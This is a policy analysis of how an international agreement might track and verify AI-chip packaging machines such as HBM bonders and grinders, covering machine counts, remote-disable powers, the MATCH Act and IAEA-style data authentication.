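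Revenue gives another rough estimate of how many machines were sold. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* puts Hanmi's revenue for the first three quarters of 2025 at $247.7 million. If all of this came from bonders priced between $1.2 million and $2 million (about 3 billion won), Hanmi sold roughly 120 to 210 of them. The article's 71.2% market share for Hanmi in that period is a share of revenue, so its share of machines could be higher or lower.

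ASMPT says its installed base of thermocompression bonders is the largest. If that was true in mid-2025, Hanmi had fewer, and the world total was probably between one and two thousand. Some of these machines make processors rather than memory. Intel owned nearly 300 in about 2022, according to SemiAnalysis. With a few hundred more arriving each year, 2,000 is a reasonable round estimate of the total in the near future.

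Comparable figures for grinders are hard to find. DISCO could presumably count them from its maintenance charts, but it doesn't seem to publish a total. There are probably many more grinders than HBM bonders, since factories use grinders for many other products.

### Why bonders are harder to track than EUV machines

An EUV machine costs at least 100 times as much as a bonder, so ASML can afford to watch each one closely. A bonder fits on an ordinary truck. Its owner might want the toolmaker's engineers to set it up again after a move, but a skilled technician could probably do this without them.

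The records are also scattered. ASML has the only list of EUV machines, but a monitor looking for thermocompression bonders would need lists from at least eight companies. TrendForce reports that Samsung has bought bonders from two Japanese companies, Toray and Shinkawa, and from its own subsidiary, SEMES. SEMES had 13.1% of bonder revenue in 2025, second to Hanmi. If it made the same share of 2,000 machines, the records for about 260 of them would belong to a company the monitor was supposed to be checking.

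Chinese toolmakers could create a similar problem on a larger scale. They are already moving into hybrid bonding, and a bonder is much easier to copy than an EUV system. A monitor would need China to share these companies' delivery records, and a way to check that the records included every machine.

In other ways, bonders are easier to track than their number suggests. HBM bonders go to few customers in large batches, and the press sometimes reports where they are going. SK hynix's 15 or so machines, for example, were meant for its plant in Cheongju, South Korea. Most HBM bonders are also fairly new, so they have had less time to be resold through brokers. Hanmi launched its model for HBM4 only in mid-2025.

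This advantage will fade. As HBM makers buy machines for new generations of memory, they may sell their old ones, which could still stack earlier generations. Chinese memory companies have reportedly shown interest in Hanmi's bonders, so they may be eager to buy used machines too. An agreement that registered bonders now, while most are with their first owners, would start from a much better list than one made five years later.

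Old grinders are probably the hardest machines to trace. DISCO may have excellent records of machines it still services, but a grinder that first changed owners fifteen years ago could be almost anywhere, and could still thin wafers.

### What 98% would leave

Suppose toolmakers have delivered 2,000 thermocompression bonders, none has been scrapped, and a monitor locates 98% of them. That would be impressive for machines from eight or more companies, but 40 would still be missing.

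At a slow but realistic rate, one bonder can stack enough memory for about 95 AI processors a day. Forty bonders could stack enough for 3,800 a day, or about 1.4 million a year. The table gives the result for other levels of accuracy.

| Share located | Missing bonders | Processors they could supply in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 3.5 million |
| 98% | 40 | 1.4 million |
| 99% | 20 | 690,000 |
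| 99.9% | 2 | 69,000 |

These figures assume that every missing bonder runs all year in a secret line with enough wafers, which is very unlikely. Most would probably be scrap, spares or clerical errors. But even if only four of the 40 were in secret use, they could supply about 139,000 processors a year. To keep the possible total below 100,000, the monitor could lose track of no more than two bonders, so it would need to locate 99.9% of all bonders.

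A balance this accurate is probably not achievable, at least once machines start changing hands, but a less accurate one would still help narrow a search. Forty bonders missing from 30 different owners look like poor bookkeeping, but if 15 of the same model went missing within a few months, all through one broker, the monitor would have good reason to investigate. The configuration in each file would also help, since a group of bonders set up for tall memory stacks is more worrying than a mixture of old models.

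The monitor would also have to check machines whose locations are on record, because a toolmaker or customer could have lied. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 entries are false. If inspectors visited 100 addresses chosen at random, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one false entry, rising to about 96% with 150 visits. But if only three entries were false, 150 visits would find one only about 21% of the time, and three bonders could supply more than 100,000 processors a year. Random visits would therefore be a good way to detect widespread false entries, but they would probably miss a small secret line.

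A monitor could also check toolmakers' records against customs records, which don't depend on the toolmaker. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) tracks China's imports of chipmaking equipment by type, including wire bonders, which connect chips with fine wires. If a country's customs office recorded 80 imported thermocompression bonders and toolmakers had records of only 60 deliveries there, second-hand imports might explain the other 20, and the monitor could ask for their serial numbers. This only works if customs officers record these bonders separately from other kinds, and if nobody smuggles them in or misdeclares them.

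## Reported powers to disable chipmaking machines from a distance

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced lithography machines. A monitor that knew a bonder was missing could not stop anyone from using it. If makers of bonders had the same power as ASML, they could help enforce an agreement as well as monitor it. But customers who feared that power might cut the connections that a monitor relies on.

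Bloomberg's account covers only EUV lithography machines. It is unclear whether any maker of bonders or grinders can shut down its machines with a remote command or a software update, so the evidence below comes from lithography, machine tools and farm machinery.

### What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

The story relied on anonymous sources, two of whom said that US officials had privately raised concerns about what would happen if China attacked Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) adds that the officials spoke to their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. In the Bangkok Post's longer version, two other sources said that the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials it could remotely disable TSMC's machines. They also said the Netherlands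 had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three parts of the US government did not reply. The Register also asked ASML about a "kill switch", which the company would not discuss, though it confirmed that its machines need a lot of maintenance.

The sources said little about the method. They said that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML could force a shut-off "as part of that". The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) interpreted this as a shutdown through the software updates that ASML supplies during maintenance, while The Register described the method as unclear. The wording could also mean a command that an engineer sends during a remote session. The sources added that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, which would be true whether or not ASML can shut them off remotely.

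TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". A factory cut off from foreign parts and engineers would stop even without a remote switch, so his remark does not necessarily refer to one, though it is sometimes taken as a hint.

During the 2026 dispute over China, ASML argued that nobody could easily run an EUV machine without its knowledge, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). That claim is about detecting use and does not show that ASML could stop a machine remotely.

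Some later writers treat the 2024 Bloomberg report as established fact. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, writes that the kill switch is "no mere gimmick" and that the Netherlands evaluated it through invasion simulations. Kumar adds no new evidence, and Bloomberg's sources described simulations of an invasion but not tests of a switch.

ASML probably told Dutch officials something like what Bloomberg reported, since two sources described it and no party denied it. But ASML had reason to sound confident when reassuring a worried government, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown.

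The Taiwan case also differs from the one a monitor would face because TSMC would presumably want its machines disabled if an invader were about to seize them. It could keep the connection open and approve the command. ASML's engineers normally need the operator's consent to take control of a screen, and a chipmaker with a secret packaging line would refuse consent or never connect the machine.

### Four things that people call a kill switch

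The phrase "kill switch" covers at least four different powers.

Of the reported powers, a live command comes closest to disabling a machine from a distance. The toolmaker sends an instruction over a network and the machine stops, perhaps within seconds. This works only if the machine is connected at that moment and the factory's security system lets the command through. A user who expects such a command can block it by unplugging the network cable.

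A toolmaker can also disable a machine through a software update. The new software might stop the machine immediately, on a set date, or after an event such as a move to another building. The machine doesn't need a network connection, because staff can install the update from a USB drive. But the toolmaker has to act before a dispute begins, and the user has to install the update. A cautious user could try it on one machine first and keep a copy of the old software.

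Letting a licence key expire can disable even an isolated machine, but not before the expiry date, which the user knows in advance.

Finally, the toolmaker can stop supplying engineers, parts and software fixes. The machine then keeps running until something breaks that the user can't repair. Bloomberg's sources said this would happen quickly with EUV machines, but older lithography machines seem to last longer. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports ending service, argues that doing so could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". Given its position, the group has no reason to exaggerate how long this would take.

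| Form of disabling | Connection needed | Speed | How the user can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live command | A working link when the toolmaker sends it | Seconds or minutes | Disconnect the machine or block remote control |
| Change in an update | A network or a USB drive, once | On installation, or at a later trigger | Refuse updates, test them first, keep the old software |
| Expired licence key | None on the day it expires | Up to a year for a yearly key | Insist on a permanent key, or bypass the check |
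| End of support | None | Weeks to years, depending on the machine | Store parts, train technicians, buy spare machines |

The delay matters because a single bonder can stack the memory for thousands of AI processors in the meantime. At the slow but realistic rate of 95 processors a day, a bonder that disappeared just after its yearly key was renewed could stack the memory for about 35,000 before the key expired. With a 90-day key, the figure would be about 8,600. If the only sanction were ending support and the bonder ran for three years without it, the total would be about 104,000.

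Bonders would probably keep working longer than EUV machines after support ends, because they are much simpler and the operators of a secret production line could strip one for parts to repair the others. Grinders might be more vulnerable in one respect, since they wear out their grinding wheels, but a factory can stockpile wheels and other companies may sell ones that fit.

A toolmaker could probably add a software lock to a bonder fairly easily, since Besi's, for example, runs on an ordinary Linux computer. Preventing the owner from bypassing the lock would be harder, because the owner has physical possession of the machine and no time limit, and could eventually replace the computer. The toolmaker would also have to persuade customers to buy a bonder that somebody else could turn off, when they could buy from several competitors instead.

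### Locks on machine tools and farm machinery

Machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, are a closer model for bonders than EUV machines are, because they cost roughly as much as a bonder or less and often change owners. Governments control exports of the most accurate machine tools because they can make parts for missiles and uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

Several makers, including the Japanese-German company DMG Mori, fit some of their machines with a relocation lock. If a sensor detects that somebody has moved the machine, it will not run until the maker or its representative unlocks it. The lock works without a network connection because the sensor and software are inside the machine.

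The request to unlock a moved machine may be more useful to a monitor than the lock. An honest owner who moves a bonder would have to contact the toolmaker, which would then learn the new location. This would help track moves between a company's own sites, which toolmakers' records can easily miss. The toolmaker would still need to check the new address, for example by sending an engineer, because an owner could give a false one. A relocation lock would also not help with a bonder that went straight from the toolmaker to a secret factory.

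It is less clear how well these locks resist a determined owner. Someone with enough skill might replace the sensor or controller, or persuade a local dealer to unlock the machine without asking questions. The locks probably stop ordinary resellers more reliably than they stop governments.

The best-known case of remote disabling comes from the war in Ukraine. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. Some of it went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. CNN's source, a local businessman, said the dealer had tracked the machines by GPS, and the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely.

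The locks therefore held at first. But the same source said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection. It is unclear whether they succeeded. The thieves could also have sold the harvesters for parts. In August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed how to take full control of the computer behind some John Deere touchscreens, given physical access to it. This suggests that possession of the machine gives an attacker a large advantage, although the demonstration did not target the anti-theft lock.

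The lesson from the Melitopol harvesters applies only partly to packaging machines. A harvester works in open fields and connects through the mobile phone network, and a thief may not think to block the signal in time. The user of a bonder has more control, because the machine works indoors and usually connects to the outside world only through the factory's own network. The thieves in Melitopol were also surprised, whereas a government planning a secret packaging line would already know about their case.

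### The MATCH Act and machines already in China

The MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines, would make cutting off support a legal sanction, even for machines that Chinese factories already own.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version of the bill before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defines servicing broadly to include work done "in-person or remote". Its examples include repairs, training, diagnosing faults, and updating software or firmware. A toolmaker that logged in to look at a machine would therefore be servicing it.

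Successive versions have treated servicing differently:

| Version | Servicing of machines in China | Time for allies to act |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, April 2026 | Cut off at all facilities of five named Chinese companies | 150 days |
| House committee text, April 2026 | Needs an export licence at key factories | 240 days, plus one extension of up to 60 |
| Defence bill, as reported in December 2026 | Needs US permission for restricted machines | 150 days |

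The details of the original version of the bill come from Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The five companies include Huawei and CXMT, which makes the type of memory chip used in HBM. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators softened the ban on servicing to a requirement for permission.

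That concession may be smaller than it sounds. Under the House text, the government would by default refuse licences to export machines to key factories. The next clause says that applications to service machines there must meet "the same standard". If that means refusal by default, most of these applications would fail. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, describes the bill as in effect a ban on ASML's servicing, but notes that the White House could decide how strictly to apply it.

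### What the bill could mean for bonders

Most of the debate is about ASML, and the House text does not name bonders or grinders. But its servicing rule is much wider than its list of especially important machines. It covers any machine in a key factory that the United States can bring under its export rules, including foreign machines that have even a small amount of controlled American content or contain chips presumably designed or made with American technology. The rule would therefore cover almost every modern bonder in those factories.

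The maker of a Korean bonder installed in a Chinese advanced-memory factory might need an export licence to diagnose a fault over the network. South Korea could issue the licence instead if it had adopted matching controls. A plant that only packages chips made elsewhere might not count as a key factory, depending on how officials interpret "production". The House text also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, so Samsung and SK hynix could keep running theirs as before.

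Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that existing US export rules already allow a response to continued servicing in China. If so, the US could impose some restrictions on support even if the bill failed.

### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but it was close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026), and by July its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it. Reiners says its chances improved after an autumn scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China.

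On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the MATCH Act and two other chip bills be added to the defence bill. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress aims to hold the final vote before its year-end break. The final wording could still change. The House version would expire after five years.

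Allies object mainly to the United States applying its law to their companies. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation instead of having them imposed. The restrictions also raise commercial worries. 葉 cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that they could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. Members of the Dutch parliament have asked their government whether a ban on servicing could expose ASML to claims for breach of contract.

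### Whether a power to disable would help a monitor

A power to disable machines could make them harder to monitor. A chipmaker may tolerate a connection that sends out a daily count of bonds. If the same connection could stop production, the chipmaker would also have to worry that a hacker or a foreign government might use it to do so, or that it might happen by mistake. Even a chipmaker with nothing to hide could disconnect its machines to protect itself, so a disconnected machine would look less suspicious.

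ASML has never publicly confirmed that it can disable a machine remotely, but news reports of this ability give customers reason to plan for its use. Bonder makers could face the same suspicion even if they haven't built a way to disable their machines.

Restrictions on support could also deprive a monitor of information. Under the MATCH Act, a toolmaker that couldn't get a licence would have to end its remote sessions as well as its visits. A softer policy could provide more information instead, if the Commerce Department granted servicing licences only if the toolmaker reported each machine's location and condition.

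Customers may also respond by changing suppliers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). His argument is plausible, and probably stronger for bonders, which are easier to copy than ASML's machines. However, Dassen has an obvious interest in making it, and China was already trying to replace foreign machines.

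Supporters of a power to disable could reply that monitoring achieves little if detected violations have no consequences. A party that expected its bonders to stop within weeks would have less reason to build a secret line. The threat could also keep machines connected. If a toolmaker supplied parts and new keys only to customers that kept sending data, a customer that disconnected its machines would lose access to both.

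Which argument is stronger depends mostly on how much the chipmaker needs the toolmaker. A chipmaker with EUV machines can't easily do without ASML, so the threat to withdraw support is credible and the chipmaker has reason to stay on good terms. A chipmaker with bonders can store parts, hire technicians and buy from other suppliers. A power to disable bonders would therefore probably deter less, and it might still frighten honest customers into disconnecting them.

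Errors would also be more likely with bonders. If a monitor asked toolmakers to disable every bonder it could not locate, a few might be in use at honest factories that keep poor records. One wrongful shutdown of an HBM line could turn chipmakers against the whole system.

An agreement could avoid some of this by keeping monitoring and enforcement separate. The monitor could use EDA connections, which can't control a machine. Sanctions would involve withholding parts, engineers or licence keys, and only after inspectors or the parties to the agreement had confirmed a violation. Chipmakers would have no reason to fear the data link itself, though they might still stockpile parts. This would be slower than disabling a machine by remote command, but such a command would probably fail anyway against a user who was trying to hide.

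## Disconnected machines, false data and ways to make data trustworthy

A chipmaker that wanted to evade monitoring could disconnect its bonders or send false data from them. Today's machines would probably not prevent either. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both problems for decades, and a monitor could borrow many of their methods. But most of those methods require access to the machines, which an unwilling state can refuse.

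### Whether a packaging machine needs an outside link

Bonders and grinders can probably run without an outside connection. Besi's thermocompression bonder does not need a network to follow a stored profile or check its readings. DISCO teaches customers to use the communication link on its DGP8761 grinder in an advanced course, separate from basic operation, which suggests that the grinder can work without the link. Other companies' machines may be different. A toolmaker could design a bonder that stops when it loses its connection, but air-gapped factories would then buy from another supplier.

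A factory can block all outside traffic while keeping its machines connected to its own host computer. The table, based mainly on Besi's specification, shows what the factory would probably lose in each case.

| Function | No outside link | No factory network either |
|---|---|---|
| Bonding with a stored recipe | Works | Works |
| Stopping when a reading is outside its limits | Works | Works |
| Loading new recipes and wafer maps | Works | Staff carry files to the machine |
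| Tracking batches of chips | Works | Staff keep records by hand |
| Software updates and licence keys | Staff carry files in | Staff carry files in |
| Remote diagnostics and automatic log collection | Lost | Lost |

A large HBM factory would struggle without its internal network, because it has to track huge numbers of chips through many machines. A secret line with a dozen bonders and one product would rarely need a new recipe, so its staff could transfer files by USB drive. Losing remote diagnostics would slow repairs but not stop production.

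### Why silence is weak evidence

Many lawful factories never connect their packaging machines to a toolmaker, often to protect trade secrets. Suppose about 1,000 bonders, half of the world's total, have never sent data outside their factories, and five of them are in a secret factory. A monitor that picked one of these 1,000 at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding one of the five.

A machine that used to send data and then stops is more suspicious. But machines also drop out for innocent reasons, such as a network fault, a repair, a move within the factory or a new security policy. Suppose that a monitor receives data from 5,000 packaging machines, that 2% of them drop out innocently each month, and that somebody diverts five machines to a secret line in the same month:

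- 5,000 machines × 2% = 100 innocent alarms
- 100 innocent alarms + 5 diverted machines = 105 alarms
- 5 ÷ 105 = about 5%

The alarm is still informative. Before it, any one machine had a 0.1% chance of being among the five, so the alarm makes diversion almost 50 times more likely. Even so, the odds are 20 to 1 that the machine is not one of the five.

The monitor could pick out a diverted machine more easily if there were fewer machines to watch. If 2% of ASML's 314 working EUV machines disconnected for innocent reasons each month, there would be about six false alarms, and one diverted machine would account for about 14% of all alarms that month. That share would probably be higher in practice, because ASML watches these machines closely and should leave fewer disconnections unexplained.

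At 2% a month, 5,000 machines would also produce 1,200 alarms a year with innocent causes. Visiting the site of each one would take about 40% as many visits as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

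The monitor could wait a week before acting. If 90% of the machines disconnected for innocent reasons came back online by then, ten of them would remain alongside the five diverted ones, and a third of the remaining alarms would be real. Waiting would do fairly little harm, since one bonder working at a slow but realistic rate could stack the memory for about 665 AI processors in a week.

Most clusters of alarms would have innocent causes, because machines in a factory share a network and one changed firewall setting can disconnect all of them. If the 5,000 machines were spread evenly over 100 factories and dropped out independently, five or more would disappear from the same factory by chance only about once every three months, but real clusters would be much more common.

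A better approach is to reduce the number of innocent dropouts. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports availability above 99.9% for the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems, which it attributes to backup components and preventive maintenance. The agency counts failures per use, so this figure can't be directly converted into a monthly dropout rate. But if a monitor cut innocent dropouts to 0.1% a month, 5,000 machines would produce only five innocent alarms a month, and half of the ten alarms in the example would be real.

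An agreement could also require a report from every declared machine, including those in air-gapped factories. Staff could carry a file out each week, much as they carry licence files in. A missing file would then be a violation that the factory would have to explain. This would not cover undeclared machines.

### Why the owner can falsify a machine's data

The owner of a bonder normally controls the computer that counts the bonds, the clock that timestamps them and the network that sends the count out of the factory. A monitor that receives only the final file therefore has to trust the owner.

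SECS/GEM messages carry no proof that they are genuine, because engineers developed the standard for a machine and a host computer in the same factory. The chipmaker owns both, so it had no reason to demand proof that its machine's data were accurate.

Power grid operators also often relied on separate networks with their own cables and neglected further protection. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021) examines the two most widely used communication protocols for controlling electricity networks. Both are more than 20 years old, and neither supports basic authentication. SECS/GEM, the protocol used in chip factories, is about as old and also came into use on closed networks.

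In *Building a Safer, More Connected Semiconductor Ecosystem*, Weber calls current standards for connecting machines inadequate for work between separate companies. Weber works for PDF Solutions, which sells a service called secureWISE to solve this problem. The service's encryption should keep outsiders from reading or changing a file on its way to the toolmaker, but it cannot correct a file that was false when it left the factory.

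### What SEMI's security standards require

On its website, SEMI summarises its three voluntary standards on the security of chipmaking machines:

| Standard | Published | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| E187 | January 2022 | Basic security in a machine's design, covering its operating system, network, protection of its computers and security monitoring |
| E188 | February 2022 | Precautions against malware when staff install, upgrade, support or restore a machine, including control of access through networks and removable media |
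| E191 | October 2024 | A report on each computer that the toolmaker supplies and that connects to the factory network, giving its identifier and the maker, name, version and any build number of its operating system |

E188 addresses incidents like TSMC's 2018 virus outbreak. E191 is meant to help factories find computers that no longer receive security updates, as Fuchigami and Dunne explain in *New SEMI Cybersecurity Standards Address the Challenges of Diverse Computing Devices*. A companion standard, E191.1, lets the factory's host request this information through SECS-II. Later versions may add a list of installed security patches.

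These standards protect a chipmaker from intruders, but the chipmaker decides who may log in, what software to approve and who reads the security records. A bonder could meet all three standards and still send a monitor a false count on its owner's instructions. Good security could even strengthen the owner's control by keeping everyone else out.

If a bonder's computer identifier changed in the E191 report, that might be a small clue that somebody had replaced the computer, and a monitor could ask why. But the report goes to the factory's host first, so the monitor would see only what the chipmaker passed on.

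### How nuclear inspectors authenticate data

The IAEA designs its equipment on the assumption that the plant's owner may cheat. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) says that the agency's security reviews treat the plant's operator, supported by the host government, as the adversary. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) adds that this adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and can probably obtain a copy to practise on. A government with a secret packaging line would fit this description.

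The data then pass through several steps:

1. A sensor takes a measurement inside a sealed enclosure that will show signs of any attempt to open it.
2. Electronics in the enclosure add a digital signature, which is a code calculated from the data and a secret key.
3. The signed data leave the enclosure over an ordinary cable or network.
4. The IAEA checks the signature. If anybody has changed the data on the way, the check fails.
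5. Inspectors visit from time to time to examine the enclosure and its seals.

After the second step, the operator can safely handle the data. In at least one installation, signed data travel over the host country's network and stay on its computers. Before that step, everything needs physical protection. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where long, unprotected cables ran from the sensors to the electronics that digitised their signals. When somebody noticed the flaw, the plant had to install several hundred metres of protective conduit with sealed junction boxes. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of the expense.

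A signature proves that data came from a particular device and that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that the device was measuring the right thing. If a bonder's own computer signed its daily count, the monitor would know only that the owner's computer had sent it.

Signed data can also protect an honest operator. Tolk and colleagues point out that an error in unsigned data could put a lawful plant under needless suspicion and lead to an investigation that disrupts its work.

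The IAEA operates this equipment on a large scale. It monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission in 2023, according to its summary for that year. Remote transmission lets staff collect data at headquarters or a regional office without visiting the plant, and gives early warning when equipment is deteriorating. In 2025 the agency had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

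In June 2025 the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment that had cost more than €259 million in total, or roughly €4,700 each. At that price, putting one device on each of 2,000 bonders would cost less than €10 million. The average includes computers and laboratory equipment, and a sensor designed for bonders would probably cost more. But a thermocompression bonder costs more than $1 million, so even a €47,000 device, ten times the average, would add only a few percent to its price.

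Inspections might cost more than the devices. The IAEA's 3,136 field verifications in 2023 took 14,302 days, or about 4.6 days each. Checking a seal on a bonder should be quicker than measuring nuclear material, but an inspector would still have to travel to the factory, which would have to provide an escort.

### Copying a signal from the owner's machine

Inspectors can sometimes get data from a plant's own sensor without the data passing through the operator's computer. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe a device that allows this, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built the prototype in a box measuring 9.5 by 6 by 4 cm.

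The box sits on the cable between the sensor and the operator's equipment, close to the sensor. The original signal passes straight through, even if the box loses power. The box copies all the data, adds the time from its own clock, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspector's computer. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages to show that it is working. Its circuits prevent it from sending any signal back to the operator's equipment, which should reassure a chipmaker worried about remote shutdowns.

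The prototype's plastic case was not yet tamper-indicating, though the engineers planned a better enclosure for a later version. The box also could not tell whether the operator's cable was disconnected, so if it was working but received no sensor data, the sensor might be either idle or disconnected. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) reports a later field test at Springfields, a nuclear site in Britain.

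On a thermocompression bonder, the bond head's temperature is the obvious signal to copy, because counting its peaks gives the number of bonds. But a full copy would also reveal the heating profile. EDAS copies data without interpreting them, whereas a version for bonders would have to count the peaks inside the sealed box and send out only the total. The monitor would then need to inspect the box's software to confirm that it counts correctly, and the chipmaker would need to inspect it to confirm that nothing else gets out.

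The prototype also works only with two older types of serial connection, and a bonder's temperature sensor may use something else. Toolmakers would probably have to design the box into the machine. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible, so it would be much better to start with new models than with the bonders already in factories. Hybrid bonders for later generations of HBM are good candidates because they are still under development, although monitoring them would mean counting a different signal.

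### Sharing equipment with the factory

The IAEA also has rules for equipment that it shares with a plant's operator. Sharing can save money and reduce the burden on the plant, but the conditions are strict:

- The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement, and experts must look for weaknesses in the shared system as well as in the equipment itself.
- The equipment stays under seal, and the operator may not touch it unless an inspector is present.
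- The IAEA maintains the parts that matter for security, and approves and installs software updates.
- The operator may have to wait for the data, and may never receive some of them.

The delay prevents an operator from seeing the IAEA's readings first and adjusting its declaration to exploit the error that every measurement contains. A monitor could apply the same rule to bonders by having the factory declare its output before seeing the sealed counter's total.

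These conditions would be unworkable for a whole bonder. Engineers adjust bonders often, and an HBM maker could not wait for an inspector whenever a bond head needed cleaning. Sealing only a small counter would be more realistic. Even then, a fault in the counter could cause a dispute about whether the factory must stop the bonder until an inspector arrives. The agreement could allow production to continue for a few days while a camera or another sensor took over the counting.

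Ordinary data from a toolmaker would not meet the IAEA's standard for shared equipment. Tolk and Zendel say that the agency may still use untrusted data from an operator's equipment to check whether other information is consistent. Toolmakers' telemetry could be used in the same way. A match between a bonder's log and a factory's declaration would prove little, but inspectors could ask about any specific discrepancy.

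### Checking the count against other evidence

A false count is harder to maintain if it must match records that other organisations keep. Four kinds of evidence seem most useful.

A power meter on a bonder can show whether the machine is running when its owner says it is idle. The electricity bill for a whole factory is much less useful, since a few bonders would account for very little of it.

**Materials.** A bonder that places 500 chips an hour and runs 95% of the day uses 11,400 chips a day. About 840 chips of 7 by 11 mm fit on a 300 mm wafer, so the bonder would need about 14 wafers a day, or more if some chips were faulty or larger. If the factory received 28 wafers a day for each such bonder, the monitor would ask what the factory did with the rest.

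Orders for parts such as bond heads and grinding wheels can show roughly how heavily a factory is using its machines, though a factory that places a large order could also be stockpiling.

**Shipments.** HBM stacks are of little use until a packaging plant joins them to processors. The plant's records of the stacks it receives should match the memory maker's shipping records.

The source of each record matters more than the number of records. A chipmaker could make its own meter readings, stock lists and shipping notes agree with one another, but it could not easily change the invoices of a wafer supplier in another country. These checks are much less useful if one company makes the wafers, stacks the memory and packages the processors, or if the state controls all of the chipmaker's suppliers.

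### A minimal report

An HBM maker is more likely to accept monitoring if the data leave out its recipes. Finch and colleagues make a related point about nuclear plants. They suggest sharing equipment first at plants that pack spent fuel for disposal, because the weights and movements of the containers are unlikely to be sensitive. For a bonder, a daily report could consist of just four items:

| Item | Example | What the monitor could check |
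|---|---|---|
| Serial number | One particular bonder | Whether it matches a toolmaker's delivery record |
| Site | A declared factory | Whether an inspector finds the machine there |
| Hours run | 22.8 | Whether power readings agree |
| Units bonded | 11,400 | Whether deliveries of wafers agree |

The report contains no temperatures, forces, chip layouts, recipe names or customers. Its running hours and number of chips placed can easily be checked against each other. In this example the bonder placed 500 chips an hour, which is plausible. A report of only 1,000 chips in 22.8 hours would need an explanation.

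The counts would still reveal how busy a factory was, which competitors and investors would like to know. The monitor would have to keep individual reports confidential.

The four items would leave out several things that matter, starting with which product was made. The 11,400 units could be 950 twelve-layer memory stacks, 1,425 eight-layer stacks or 11,400 phone processors. A fifth item, the number of layers per stack, would remove most of this uncertainty. HBM makers already advertise this number, so reporting it would reveal little.

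A factory could also hide stacks by understating its yield. If it built 950 stacks a day and 80% were good, but it claimed that only 60% were, it could declare 570 good stacks and keep the other 190. That is enough memory for about 24 processors a day, or roughly 8,700 a year. A 60% yield would be plausible, since Samsung's HBM4 yield was below that as recently as February 2026. The bonder's report would still be accurate, so the monitor would have to count rejected stacks or watch the factory destroy them to catch this.

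The report also cannot show what happens to a stack after it leaves the bonder. It covers only declared machines, so it cannot replace delivery records in a search for a secret factory.

### What works without a state's consent

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how much monitoring equipment depends on consent. In June 2025 Iran announced that it had ended cooperation with the agency, and it removed cameras and other monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. In a letter of 29 January 2026, the agency told Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material (IAEA (2026)). In February 2026 the agency stopped all field verification in Iran, according to its director general's statement to its board (IAEA (2026)). A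 later board document records grave concern that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA (2026)).

In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached an interim accord. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said it required access for inspectors, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to grant it. On their return, the inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026).

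Signatures and seals could not make Iran keep the cameras. But the agency knew it had lost camera coverage and could say so publicly, which is much better than believing false data. Its seals could also later provide evidence of what had happened in its absence.

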